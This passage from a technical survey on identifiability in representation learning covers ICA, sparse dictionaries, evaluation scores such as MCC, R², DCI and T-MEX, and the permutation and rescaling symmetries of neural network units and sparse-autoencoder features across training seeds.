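When the exponent is below 2, rotating the code makes a common kind of change, in which one latent moves and the rest stay still, improbable. When the exponent is above 2, rotation makes the same change too probable. The rotation is undetectable only when the exponent is exactly 2, the Gaussian case.

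The same reasoning covers all angles and any number of latents. The squared entries in each column of a rotation matrix sum to 1. If an entry v is strictly between 0 and 1 in absolute value, |v|^α is larger than v² when α is below 2 and smaller when α is above 2. So when α is not 2, the sum of |v|^α over a column can equal 1 only if every entry is 0, 1 or −1, which makes the matrix a signed permutation.

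The guarantee from Ahuja and colleagues described earlier covers every exponent other than 2. It allows any known distribution for the initial state, so an offset can remain. For example, if a latent starts out uniform between 0 and 1, 1 − z fits as well as z. They also show that the shape of the step distribution can be unknown if the steps are independent, non-Gaussian and very small. Over a small enough step, any smooth map is nearly linear, so the argument for linear mixtures applies at each point.

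In practice, SlowVAE uses an exponent of 1, which simplifies the training loss. On pedestrian outlines taken from driving footage about 0.15 seconds apart, its MCC was 0.80, compared with 0.68 and 0.59 for two earlier methods. At 0.05 seconds apart, its MCC was 0.66. On drawn shapes that moved and changed size like objects in YouTube videos, all three methods scored about 0.5. Setting the exponent to 2 made the results much worse, as the theorem predicts. Real videos also violate the independence assumption, since an object that approaches the camera usually changes position and apparent size together.

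### Moving one coordinate at a time

If someone can intervene in the scene, the latents can be recovered up to permutation and rescaling even if they depend on one another, and they can follow any continuous distribution. Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio (2022) prove this in *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Sparse Perturbations*. Their method, which Mansouri and colleagues later adapted to look-alike objects, compares images from before and after a small change to one latent. The learner is not told which latent changed or by how much, so it guesses a coordinate and a distance for each change and fits the encoder to those guesses.

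Let a be the map from the true latents to the code. If a push adds b to the latents and the learner guesses b′, then for every state z

a(z + b) = a(z) + b′

With one push for each latent and a regularity condition on a, this implies that a(z) = Az + c for some invertible matrix A and offset c. Substituting this gives Ab = b′. Since b and b′ each have one non-zero entry, so does every column of A. The code therefore equals the true latents up to permutation, rescaling and an offset.

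For example, suppose one push raises a red ball by 0.2 metres and another raises a blue ball by 0.5 metres. The learner guesses a change of 1 in the second coordinate for the red ball and a change of 1 in the first coordinate for the blue one. The resulting code is

ẑ = (2 × blue height + c₁, 5 × red height + c₂)

The regularity condition does real work here. Suppose every push moves a ball by exactly 0.5 metres, and consider the code

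ẑ₁ = z₁ + 0.05 sin(4πz₂)  
ẑ₂ = z₂

Raising the second ball by 0.5 metres moves the sine wave through exactly one period, so ẑ₁ does not change. The code responds to every push as the true heights would, but its first coordinate mixes the two balls. In their earlier paper on mechanisms, Ahuja and colleagues conjecture that all analytic functions (those that equal their Taylor series near every point) satisfy the condition, but this sine wave is a counterexample. Giving each ball pushes of two sizes whose ratio is irrational solves the problem, because no continuous wave can repeat after both.

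The learner also has to know that each push moves only one latent. If each push instead moves both coordinates of a ball, and the learner knows which pushes act on the same ball, the code separates the balls but may mix the two coordinates of each. Overlapping pushes can undo this mixing. For example, if some pushes move both coordinates of ball 1 and others move the horizontal coordinates of both balls, the learner can isolate ball 1's horizontal position because it is the only latent that both groups of pushes affect.

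Pushes along one coordinate gave an MCC between 0.975 and 0.994 on images of two to four balls. On synthetic data with 6 to 20 latents, Ahuja and colleagues used overlapping pairs of coordinates and obtained scores between 0.81 and 0.99.

The SlowVAE and push theorems both yield a linear relation to the true latents because they constrain the sizes of changes. Weaker information may separate the latents without determining their spacing. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) studies images with class labels, such as "shark" and "turtle". A shark is a predator and a turtle has a shell, but both live in the ocean. Comparing the two classes separates the concepts that belong to only one of them from those they share. If the classes are diverse enough, and the learned links between classes and concepts are as sparse as possible, the learner recovers every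 class-dependent concept up to permutation and a separate nonlinear function for each concept. These functions remain because the theorem doesn't restrict the distribution of each concept, so a stretched version is equally admissible.

### Sparse combinations from a dictionary

Dictionary learning excludes rotations by assuming that few latents are active at once. Each observation is y = Dz, where the columns of D are called atoms and at most k entries of z are non-zero. D can have more atoms than y has dimensions, and in a sparse autoencoder it usually does.

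Uniqueness depends on the spark of D, which is the smallest number of columns that are linearly dependent. In symbols,

spark(D) = min{‖z‖₀ : Dz = 0, z ≠ 0}

where ‖z‖₀ is the number of non-zero entries in z. If spark(D) > 2k, no observation has two different codes with at most k non-zero entries. Suppose Dz = Dw for two such codes. Then D(z − w) = 0, but z − w has at most 2k non-zero entries, fewer than the spark, so it must be zero.

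The three atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) in a plane have spark 3, because any two are independent but all three are dependent. If one atom is active at a time, the condition holds because 3 > 2. If two can be active, it fails because 3 < 4. For example, the point (3, 3) is three times the last atom, but also three times the first plus three times the second. In n dimensions, any n + 1 atoms are dependent, so the condition can hold only if k is at most n/2.

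The learner also has to find the dictionary. With one active atom at a time, the data in this example lie on three lines through the origin. The lines determine the directions of the atoms, so a rotated dictionary would not fit the data, but they don't determine the atoms' order, length or sign.

When more atoms can be active, the data must show them in enough combinations. If two atoms always appeared together in the same proportion, a learner could merge them into one. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) proves that a suitable set of k × C(m, k)² codes is enough to guarantee recovery for every dictionary of m atoms that satisfies the spark condition, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k atoms out of m. For ten atoms with two active at a time, that is 4,050 codes. With such a set, any other dictionary and k-sparse codes that fit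 the data differ from the originals only by permutation and rescaling. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018) calls this property essential uniqueness.

*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) extends the guarantee to noisy data, where the dictionary and codes are unique up to an error that depends on the noise. The condition is hard to check because computing the spark is NP-hard. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) notes that practitioners often rely on substitute conditions.

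### Rotations of Gaussian latents

ICA and SlowVAE both fail when the latents and their steps are Gaussian. This is the setting of the LeJEPA theorem, which shows that the latents can be recovered up to an unknown rotation Q. Zheng and colleagues point out that no criterion based only on the distribution of the code can find Q, because every rotated code has the same distribution. Their method, DSReg, instead uses how the observations depend on the latents.

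The footprint of a latent is the set of observed variables it affects. Suppose position affects sensors 1, 2 and 3, while colour affects sensors 3 and 4, giving five links between latents and sensors. If a rotation mixes position and colour, each new coordinate generally affects all four sensors, so the number of links rises to eight. DSReg searches for the rotation that minimizes the number of links.

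Zheng and colleagues prove that this search recovers every latent up to order and sign under two conditions. No two latents may have exactly the same footprint, though one footprint may lie entirely inside another. There must also be no cancellation, meaning that an observed variable's rates of response to different latents must not satisfy a fixed linear relation. A linear generator can easily violate this condition. Consider

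x₁ = z₁ + z₂  
x₂ = z₁ − z₂  
x₃ = z₁

The footprints differ, and there are five links. After a 45-degree rotation, x₁ and x₂ each depend on a single coordinate and x₃ depends on both. That makes four links, so the search would choose the mixture. Although nonlinearity makes ICA fail, it can therefore help here, because responses that vary from state to state are less likely to cancel.

The condition on footprints is weaker than the conditions in earlier work on generator structure, but ordinary video can still violate it. If both bouncing balls can reach every part of the screen, each of their coordinates affects every pixel in some state, so all the footprints are the same. DSReg would then need observed variables that respond more selectively than pixels.

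DSReg can be applied to an already trained model, since it only has to find a rotation of the existing code. Zheng and colleagues report that it improved recovery of individual latents with no loss of predictive accuracy in tests that included synthetic data and learned visual encoders.

### Dependent components in several domains

Independence is often implausible. Brain regions, for example, are active together. Xu, Parkkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures*, replace it with a comparison between domains, such as different people in a brain-imaging study. They assume that the components have the same joint distribution in every domain and mix through the same matrix A, but that their strengths vary. In domain τ, the observations are

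x = AD_τ z

where D_τ is a diagonal matrix of strengths. The domains do not need matching samples, so the recordings can come from different people at different times.

To see how this excludes mixtures, take two components with unit variance and a correlation of 0.5 in one domain, and suppose the first component is doubled in another. Their correlation is still 0.5, because rescaling never changes the size of a correlation. But the correlation between their sum and their difference changes from 0 to 0.65, so no rescaling of the sum and difference turns one covariance matrix into the other. A learner can therefore reject this mixture.

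The method uses only variances and covariances, so it works for Gaussian components too. Xu and colleagues prove that C(n + 3, 4) domains are enough for n components if their strengths vary sufficiently. That is 5 domains for two components and 715 for ten. This number covers the worst case, and far fewer domains were often enough in their simulations.

The matrix A is then known up to permutation and rescaling. The components may also have a different sign in each domain, because a learner cannot distinguish a flipped component from a negative strength. If all the strengths within each domain have the same sign, this ambiguity disappears.

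### Factor scores that remain undetermined

All the guarantees so far allow a learner to calculate the latents exactly once it has found the right encoder. Noise can prevent this even after the rotation problem has been solved. Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation*, examines the factor model

x = Λξ + ε

where ξ contains the common factors, Λ contains their weights, and ε is noise specific to each observed variable. In an intelligence test, x would be a person's scores on the individual tasks and ξ might be general ability.

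Suppose the weights and noise variances are known exactly and extra restrictions have fixed the rotation. With p tasks and m factors, each person still has p + m unknown values but only p scores. The best linear estimate of a factor has some correlation ρ with the factor itself, and the rest of the factor is unpredictable from the scores. Reversing the sign of that unpredictable part gives another variable that fits the model equally well. The correlation between the two versions is

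2ρ² − 1

At ρ = 0.707, which may look like a fairly good estimate, two equally valid versions of the factor can be completely uncorrelated.

Adding tasks reduces the indeterminacy, but adding people does not. If there is one factor and half the variance of each task score is signal and half is noise, then ρ² = p/(p + 1) for p tasks. The lowest correlation between two valid versions of the factor is 0.5 with 3 tasks, 0.8 with 9, and 0.98 with 99. Peeters shows that the indeterminacy vanishes as the number of suitable observed variables grows without limit, and concludes that factor models suit very high-dimensional data better than short questionnaires.

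Psychologists have argued about the meaning of this result since the late 1920s, when Wilson objected that several different variables could serve as Spearman's general intelligence factor. Bartholomew later treated the problem as ordinary uncertainty about each person's score on the factor, which a probability distribution can express. Peeters replies that such a distribution describes the indeterminacy without removing it. Both agree that the test scores do not determine the factor. Noise allows people with different abilities to obtain the same test scores, so the mapping from abilities to scores is not invertible.

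### Assumptions and remaining ambiguities

| Assumption | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Linear mixing of independent Gaussian sources with unit variance | Any rotation or reflection |
| Linear mixing of independent sources, at most one of them Gaussian | Permutation and rescaling |
| Nonlinear mixing of independent sources, with independent samples | Nonlinear mixtures of the sources |
| Nonlinear mixing, with independent generalised Laplace steps of known scale and known exponent other than 2 | Permutation and sign flips, plus an offset if the initial distribution allows one |
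| Nonlinear mixing, with pushes to one latent at a time and the regularity condition | Permutation, rescaling and an offset |
| The same, with pushes to separate known groups of latents | Order of the groups, linear mixing within each group and an offset |
| Nonlinear mixing, with sufficiently diverse classes and sparse links to concepts | Permutation and a separate nonlinear function for each class-dependent concept |
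| Sparse codes with spark(D) > 2k and sufficiently varied data | Permutation and rescaling |
| Gaussian latents already known up to rotation, with distinct footprints and no cancellation | Permutation and sign flips |
| Linear mixing of dependent components whose strengths vary across enough domains | Permutation, rescaling and possibly a separate sign in each domain |
| Noisy factor model with known weights and fixed rotation | The part of each factor that the observations cannot predict |

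## Comparing two codes that differ in order and scale

Suppose the heights of a red ball and a blue ball vary independently, and an encoder returns the blue height in centimetres followed by the red height in metres. This code is perfect apart from order and unit. But if we correlate its first coordinate with the red height and its second with the blue height, both correlations are zero. Comparing coordinate by coordinate gives the code a low score because of an order that the data could not determine.

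Correlation stays the same when a variable is multiplied by a positive constant or shifted by an offset, and taking the absolute value removes the sign. Differences in scale therefore don't affect the comparison. The order can still differ, so we have to decide which coordinate to compare with which latent.

### Pairing coordinates with latents

Take a code with three coordinates and the following absolute correlations with three latents:

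| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate 1 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Coordinate 2 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Coordinate 3 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

The diagonal entries average only 0.18. A greedy method takes the largest entry, deletes its row and column, and repeats. It pairs coordinate 1 with latent 2 (0.95) and coordinate 2 with latent 1 (0.90), which leaves coordinate 3 with latent 3 (0.30), for a total of 2.15. Pairing coordinate 2 with latent 3 (0.85) instead lets coordinate 3 pair with latent 1 (0.88), which raises the total to 2.68.

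To check that no pairing has a higher total, we can assign the numbers 0.95, 0.85 and 0.83 to the rows and 0.05, 0 and 0 to the columns. No entry in the table exceeds the sum of its row and column numbers. A one-to-one pairing uses each row and each column once, so its total cannot exceed the sum of all six numbers, which is 2.68.

Finding the best pairing is called the assignment problem. With 20 coordinates there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ pairings, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without trying them all. *CorrIndex* (Sobhani, Comon and colleagues, 2022) states that the computation needed by the best exact methods grows with the cube of the number of coordinates.

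Sobhani and colleagues also show how two shortcuts distort the result. Taking the largest entry in each column is too optimistic, because two latents can share a coordinate. In the table above, it uses coordinate 2 twice and gives 2.70. Going through the columns in a fixed order and deleting each row once it is used can be too pessimistic. In their three-by-three example, the error was 1.15 going left to right and 0.60, the correct value, going right to left.

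The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the average over the best pairing:

MCC = (1/d) max_π Σᵢ |corr(zᵢ, ẑ_π(i))|

where d is the number of latents and π ranges over all permutations. For the table, it is 2.68/3, or 0.89. Xu and colleagues point out that several recent implementations use a squared variant. Averaging the squares of the three matched correlations gives 0.80, so two papers could report different scores for the same code.

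### What each score ignores

With Pearson correlation, MCC is unaffected by the order of the latents or by their units, signs and offsets, but it falls if the code is a nonlinear function of the latent. For example, if a latent is Gaussian and the code returns its cube, the correlation is only 0.77. Rank correlation compares the order of the values instead of the values themselves, so it remains 1 in absolute value for any function that always rises or always falls. The choice may matter little in practice. In the experiments of *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023), MCC was almost identical with either correlation.

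R² measures how well a probe, usually a linear regression, predicts the latents from the whole code. It is the share of the latents' variance that the probe explains. Since the probe can undo any invertible linear map, R² ignores linear mixing. Take four independent latents with unit variance and the code

ẑ₁ = (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄)/2  
ẑ₂ = (z₁ − z₂ + z₃ − z₄)/2  
ẑ₃ = (z₁ + z₂ − z₃ − z₄)/2  
ẑ₄ = (z₁ − z₂ − z₃ + z₄)/2

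This is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. Half the sum of the four coordinates equals z₁, and similar sums recover the other latents, so R² is 1. But every coordinate has an absolute correlation of 0.5 with every latent, so MCC is 0.5 however we pair them. The same construction gives an MCC of 0.71 with two latents and 0.25 with sixteen. For two independent latents, 0.71 is the lowest MCC that any rotation can give, though it may look respectable.

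Some evaluations combine the two approaches. *Score Matched Neural Exponential Families for Likelihood-Free Inference* (2020) describes a "weak MCC", which aligns the codes linearly before matching them, so the rotated code would score 1.

DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. A probe predicts each latent from the code, and the evaluator records how much each prediction depends on each coordinate. For a given coordinate, these importances are converted into shares p₁, …, p_d that sum to 1, and its disentanglement is

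1 + Σⱼ pⱼ log_d pⱼ

With two latents, a coordinate that matters for predicting only one of them scores 1, a coordinate with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.53, and an even split scores 0. The overall score averages these coordinate scores, giving more weight to the coordinates the probe uses most. Completeness uses the same calculation to measure whether each latent depends on a single coordinate, and informativeness measures how accurately the probe predicts the latents.

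*DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu et al., 2022) connects these scores to identifiability. Suppose the code has as many coordinates as there are latents, all variables have unit variance, and all three scores are 1. If the probe is linear, the code equals the latents up to permutation and sign. If the probe is nonlinear, each coordinate may be a nonlinear function of a different latent. The nonlinear case also requires an importance measure that is zero only for coordinates the probe ignores, which some common measures do not guarantee.

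They tested the scores on photographs of a robot arm with seven labelled factors, such as object colour and camera height. An even linear mixture of the labels had perfect informativeness but a disentanglement score of only 0.13 (in theory it should be 0). Raw pixels scored 0.22 for disentanglement with a neural network as the probe but 0.84 with a random forest, higher than any of the trained models. Disentanglement scores are therefore comparable only between codes evaluated with the same kind of probe. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) applies these scores to features that interpretability methods extract from neural networks.

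A code with a low disentanglement score can still be useful. If the next step is a linear model, it can undo the mixing itself. Eastwood and colleagues also measured explicitness, which is high when a simple probe predicts the latents as well as a complex one does. Across 30 codes, when the probes were neural networks, explicitness had a correlation of 0.96 with performance on simple prediction tasks, while disentanglement and completeness correlated much more weakly.

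The Amari distance compares two mixing matrices A and B, such as the true and estimated matrices in ICA. With P = A⁻¹B, it is

Σᵢ (Σⱼ |pᵢⱼ| / maxₖ |pᵢₖ| − 1) + Σⱼ (Σᵢ |pᵢⱼ| / maxₖ |pₖⱼ| − 1)

The distance is zero exactly when P has one non-zero entry in each row and column, which means the matrices differ only by permutation and rescaling. For two sources, the largest possible distance is 4, which occurs with a 45-degree rotation. A non-zero distance can depend on the units of the components. If P has rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), the distance is 2, but multiplying the first column by 10 reduces it to 1.25. The components therefore need a common scale, such as unit variance, before different estimates can be compared.

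| Score | Order | Unit and sign | Separate nonlinear function on each coordinate | Linear mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCC, Pearson | Ignores | Ignores | Penalises | Usually penalises |
| MCC, rank | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores if invertible and continuous | Usually penalises |
| R², linear probe | Ignores | Ignores | Penalises | Ignores |
| DCI disentanglement | Ignores | Ignores after standardising | Ignores with a flexible probe | Penalises |
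| Amari distance | Ignores | Ignores after standardising | Does not apply | Penalises |

The right score depends on what a theorem guarantees. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026), for example, uses MCC where its theory guarantees recovery of individual latents and R² where it guarantees recovery of only a subspace. The two scores are also on different scales, so a correlation of 0.8 corresponds to an R² of 0.64.

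### Testing the scores on constructed codes

A surprising score from a trained model may reflect a flaw in either the model or the metric. To rule out the model, Joshi and colleagues drew latents from a known distribution and computed the codes from them with chosen formulas, so they knew in advance which codes should score high. Most experiments used 5 or 10 latents and 1,000 samples. They also reviewed 62 papers on causal representation learning and nonlinear ICA, of which 25 relied on MCC, nine on R² and two on DCI.

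**Correlated latents.** Correlation between the latents can hide mixing from MCC. In their worked case, three latents have unit variance, the second and third have correlation ρ, and the first is uncorrelated with both. The code recovers the first latent perfectly and mixes the others:

ẑ₂ = z₂ + εz₃  
ẑ₃ = εz₂ + z₃

with ε between 0 and 1. The best pairing matches ẑ₂ with z₂ and ẑ₃ with z₃, and both correlations are

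r = (1 + ερ) / √(1 + ε² + 2ερ)

so MCC = (1 + 2r)/3. With ε = 0.5, the code is equally mixed in every row of this table:

| ρ | r | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| −0.5 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The score is lowest at ρ = −ε and approaches 1 as ρ approaches 1 or −1, because two almost identical latents are also almost identical to most of their mixtures. In the simulations, mixed codes scored up to 0.97. DCI disentanglement had the opposite problem, falling close to zero even for moderate mixing.

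Joshi and colleagues state the limit of 1 for linearly mixed codes in general, but it holds only if the weights in a coordinate do not cancel. When they do, correlation between the latents can lower MCC instead of raising it. For example, if a code consists of the sum and difference of two latents, each divided by √2, its MCC falls from 0.71 to 0.60 as ρ rises from 0 to 0.9, because the difference becomes less correlated with each latent.

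They also report that MCC changes more with ρ than with the condition number κ, which they use to measure mixing. This is weaker evidence against MCC, because κ compares how much a map stretches different directions. Every rotation has κ = 1, however thoroughly it mixes the latents.

If a code perfectly recovers one of ten latents and omits the rest, its MCC is 1 because only matched pairs count toward the score. Its R² is about 0.1 because the probe cannot predict the other nine.

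The results for DCI disentanglement conflict. Joshi and colleagues prove that the score approaches 1 with unlimited data, because a latent that no coordinate predicts has almost no weight in the average. Yet they describe a steady decline in one of their own plots. The normalisation may explain this. In the version Eastwood and colleagues define, the importances for each latent sum to 1, so a missing latent adds as much noise to the score as a recovered latent adds signal.

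Leaving out a latent does not always lose information. If z₂ = z₁³, a code that contains z₁ does not need z₂. R² and disentanglement stayed near 1 in this case, as they should. But when the omitted latent depended on two others, as voltage depends on current and resistance, both scores fell as if information had been lost.

A code may also have more coordinates than there are latents. For example, it can represent an angle by its sine and cosine, which together determine the angle although neither does alone. MCC pairs the angle with only one of them. For codes of this kind, MCC fell from about 0.85 with two coordinates per latent to about 0.65 with ten, even though every latent remained recoverable. For linear mixtures, the disentanglement score instead rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 coordinates per latent to about 0.80 with ten, although the coordinates were as mixed as before. Of the oversized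 codes tested, only those made of rescaled copies of the latents got stable scores from every method.

**Random codes.** Random numbers should score zero, but matching selects the largest chance correlations. With n samples, a chance correlation has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, and the largest of m such correlations is about

√(2 log m / n)

Joshi and colleagues report MCCs of about 0.3, 0.5 and 0.83 for random codes with 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 coordinates per sample. They advise against trusting MCC when there are more than 0.1 coordinates per sample.

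The problem is real, but these numbers look too high. The formula values listed beside them (0.21, 0.30 and 0.48) correspond to ten coordinates, which means 20 samples in the last case. MCC cannot exceed the average of the largest correlation for each latent, and that average should be only about 0.4 with ten coordinates and 20 samples. The ratio of coordinates to samples is also a poor guide, because the number of samples matters much more than the number of coordinates. The formula gives 0.21 for 10 coordinates and 100 samples, and 0.20 for 4,096 coordinates and 400 samples, although the ratio is about 100 times higher in the second case.

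Joshi and colleagues recommend reporting the score of a random code of the same size as a baseline. Another precaution is to choose the pairing on one part of the data and calculate the correlations on the rest, so that chance matches in the first part don't inflate the score. *ICE-BeeM* (2020) does this with the two halves of its test set.

### Latents that cause one another

For correlated latents, Joshi and colleagues recommend R². It does remain stable, but it cannot show whether each coordinate follows only one latent. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, give an example in which one latent causes another:

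z₂ = a z₁ + e

where e is independent noise. A coordinate that is an exact copy of z₁ predicts z₂ with

R² = a² Var(z₁) / (a² Var(z₁) + Var(e))

If a = 1, Var(z₁) = 1 and Var(e) = 0.25, this is 0.8. The score is high because the latents are causally related; the coordinate contains nothing about z₂ beyond what z₁ determines. They also say that MCC would be 1 for a code that linearly mixes two causally related latents. By the formula for r above, that is true only in the limit of perfect correlation, though the score can come close to 1.

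Their alternative, T-MEX, tests whether a coordinate still depends on a latent once all the other latents are known. A copy of z₁ passes, because with z₁ fixed it has no remaining connection to z₂. A mixture of z₁ and z₂ fails, because it still changes with z₂ when z₁ is fixed. The evaluator specifies which coordinates should depend on which latents, runs a statistical test for every pair, and counts the disagreements, so lower scores are better. If the specification is correct, the expected score is at most

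α × (pairs that should be independent) + (1 − β) × (pairs that should be dependent)

where α is the tests' false-alarm rate and β is their power to detect a real dependence. For one coordinate that should follow only the first of three latents, with α = 0.05 and β = 1, the limit is 0.1.

Yao and colleagues tried this on three models, using 50 simulated datasets of 4,096 observations each:

| Model | T-MEX | R² for z₁ | R² for z₂ | R² for z₃ |
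|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Insufficiently trained | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Fully trained, then deliberately mixed | 2.00 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

By R² alone, the mixed code seems to be a good measurement of z₁, and it even looks less contaminated by z₂ and z₃ than the correct code. T-MEX detected both unwanted dependences in every dataset. It also tracked the error in causal effect estimates when the researchers used each code to adjust for z₁. In a second experiment, with videos of ants, they compared models that classified behaviour with over 80% accuracy. Those with a T-MEX of 0 gave less biased estimates of a treatment effect than those with a T-MEX of 1.

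T-MEX requires the evaluator to state which coordinate should follow which latent, so a code in unknown order must be matched first. Each test gives only a yes or no, so with enough data, slight mixing counts as much as an even mixture. In their comparison, Joshi and colleagues concluded that T-MEX also fails when a code drops latents or has extra dimensions.

### What a high MCC establishes

An MCC of exactly 1 is strong evidence that the code equals the latents up to permutation, rescaling and an offset, provided that the code has as many coordinates as there are latents and the sample is large. A Pearson correlation of 1 or −1 means that one variable is a linear function of the other, so this conclusion holds even if the latents are correlated with one another.

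Scores slightly below 1 are harder to interpret. *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* (2025) proves that a code close to a permutation and rescaling must have a high MCC. For example, if the latents have equal variance, the unwanted linear weights in each coordinate add up to at most 5% of the main weight, and the nonlinear remainder is at most 2% of the main term, the theorem guarantees an MCC of at least 0.86. But a high MCC does not imply that the code is close to a permutation and rescaling. An MCC of 0.96 could come from the mixed code above with ρ = 0.5, from an unmixed code with a little noise, or from 20 coordinates of which 19 are perfect and one has a correlation of 0.2 with its latent.

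Reporting each matched correlation separately would show the one bad coordinate, and reporting the correlations among the latents would show whether they could be masking a mixture. The score also depends on the pairing rule. Xu and colleagues also calculate MCC separately for each domain and average the results, so a code that orders its components differently in each domain can still score 1. For look-alike objects, a low score may reflect the limit for any fixed pairing, which Mansouri and colleagues put at 1/k.

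The true latents are usually unknown outside simulations, so *ICE-BeeM* also calculates MCC between the codes of two models trained from different random starting points. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) uses the median of such scores to choose training settings. A high MCC between runs is evidence that the codes are statistically identifiable, but not that they match the true latents.

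## Hidden units and sparse-autoencoder features across training runs

Researchers also compare training runs when they study language models, whose true latents are unknown. The runs often differ only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights. Some of the differences between the results are just reordering and rescaling, because neural networks have these symmetries too.

### Reordering and rescaling hidden units

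A hidden unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies a nonlinear function σ. A network with one hidden layer then adds up the units' results:

output = Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ · x + bⱼ)

Here wⱼ holds the input weights of unit j, bⱼ is its bias, and aⱼ holds its output weights. A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so swapping two units along with their weights and biases leaves the function unchanged.

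The function σ is often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For any c > 0, ReLU(cu) = c ReLU(u). We can therefore multiply a unit's input weights and constant by c and divide its output weights by c, as *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) sets out. For example, at x = 4,

3 × ReLU(2x − 1) + 5 × ReLU(6 − x) = 3 × 7 + 5 × 2 = 31

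If we multiply the first unit's input weight and bias by 10 and divide its output weight by 10, its contribution at x = 4 is 0.3 × ReLU(20x − 10) = 0.3 × 70, which is still 21. A negative scaling constant doesn't work. Scaling by −1, for example, gives ReLU(−7) = 0, so the unit contributes 0 instead of 21.

*The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) traces both freedoms to equivariances of σ. If W₁ and W₂ contain the weights of two successive layers and an invertible matrix A commutes with σ, then

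W₂ σ(W₁x) = (W₂A⁻¹) σ(AW₁x)

so the second layer can undo A. Every σ that acts on each unit separately commutes with permutations. ReLU also commutes with multiplication by positive constants, and the function tanh commutes with sign flips.

Mixing units does not commute with ReLU. Suppose two units have the values 1 and −1 before ReLU, and a matrix A adds half of the second to the first. Mixing and then applying ReLU gives 0.5 for the first unit. Applying ReLU first changes the values to 1 and 0, so the first unit is still 1 after mixing. The only invertible matrices that commute with ReLU combine a permutation with positive rescaling. A layer of d units therefore has d! orders and d free scale factors, as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts them.

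This protection against mixing depends on the inputs. If two units have positive values h₁ and h₂ on every input, ReLU never changes them, and

a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ = a₁(h₁ + h₂) + (a₂ − a₁)h₂

The first unit can then compute the sum without changing the output. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) discusses freedoms beyond permutation and rescaling, and cites a proof that certain architectures have parameter settings with no such freedoms.

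The order of hidden units is arbitrary, so unit 17 in one run has no special connection to unit 17 in another. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) looks for "universal" units, which activate on the same inputs in models trained from different seeds. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tracks such units as five models train. Over 80% of them remained universal at later checkpoints, and disabling them significantly worsened the models' predictions.

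Reordering and rescaling hidden units can make two networks match exactly only if they compute the same function. Two training runs normally produce somewhat different functions, so even a perfect matching method cannot remove every difference between their units.

### Sparse autoencoders and their symmetries

A single hidden unit often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate them by rewriting a network's activations as a sum of a few learned directions. If x is now a vector of N activations, the SAE computes

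z = σ(Wx + b)  
x̂ = b′ + z₁d₁ + … + z_K d_K

The directions dᵢ are the columns of a dictionary D, and K is usually larger than N. Training makes x̂ close to x while keeping most coefficients zᵢ at zero. A ReLU SAE encourages this sparsity by penalizing the sum of the coefficients, while a TopK SAE keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. Researchers call each direction, together with its coefficient, a feature.

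An SAE is itself a network with one hidden layer, so its features can be reordered. Permuting the rows of W, the entries of b and the columns of D in the same way leaves x̂ unchanged. With ReLU, multiplying row i of W and entry i of b by c > 0 and dividing dᵢ by c also leaves x̂ unchanged. For example, with c = 10, a coefficient of 3 on the direction (0.6, 0.8) becomes a coefficient of 30 on (0.06, 0.08), and both contribute (1.8, 2.4).

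Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that the usual training recipe removes the freedom to rescale by giving every direction length 1. Without that constraint, training could make a ReLU SAE's penalty arbitrarily small by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the directions to compensate. In a TopK SAE, rescaling one feature can change which features are active. If k = 1 and two features have the values 3 and 2, doubling the second makes it the active one. Only rescaling all features by the same factor always preserves their ranking.

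In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) used these symmetries to check a matching procedure. Li permuted and rescaled the features of trained ReLU SAEs, and the Hungarian algorithm recovered the permutation every time. In all 640 tests, removing a feature from the original SAE had the same effect as removing its counterpart from the altered copy.

Requiring directions to have length 1 and coefficients to be non-negative fixes each feature's scale and sign. If two runs learned the same features, matching them would therefore pair each direction with an identical one.

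### Differences that remain after matching

Paulo and Belrose tested this with two TopK SAEs for one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on the same 8 billion tokens (words or word fragments) in the same order, and the two differed only in their random seed.

They matched the features twice, once by their rows of W and once by their directions in D. A feature counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. This threshold is well above chance because Pythia-160M's activations have 768 dimensions. By the formula for chance matches in the previous section, the closest of 32,768 random directions would have a similarity of only about 0.16.

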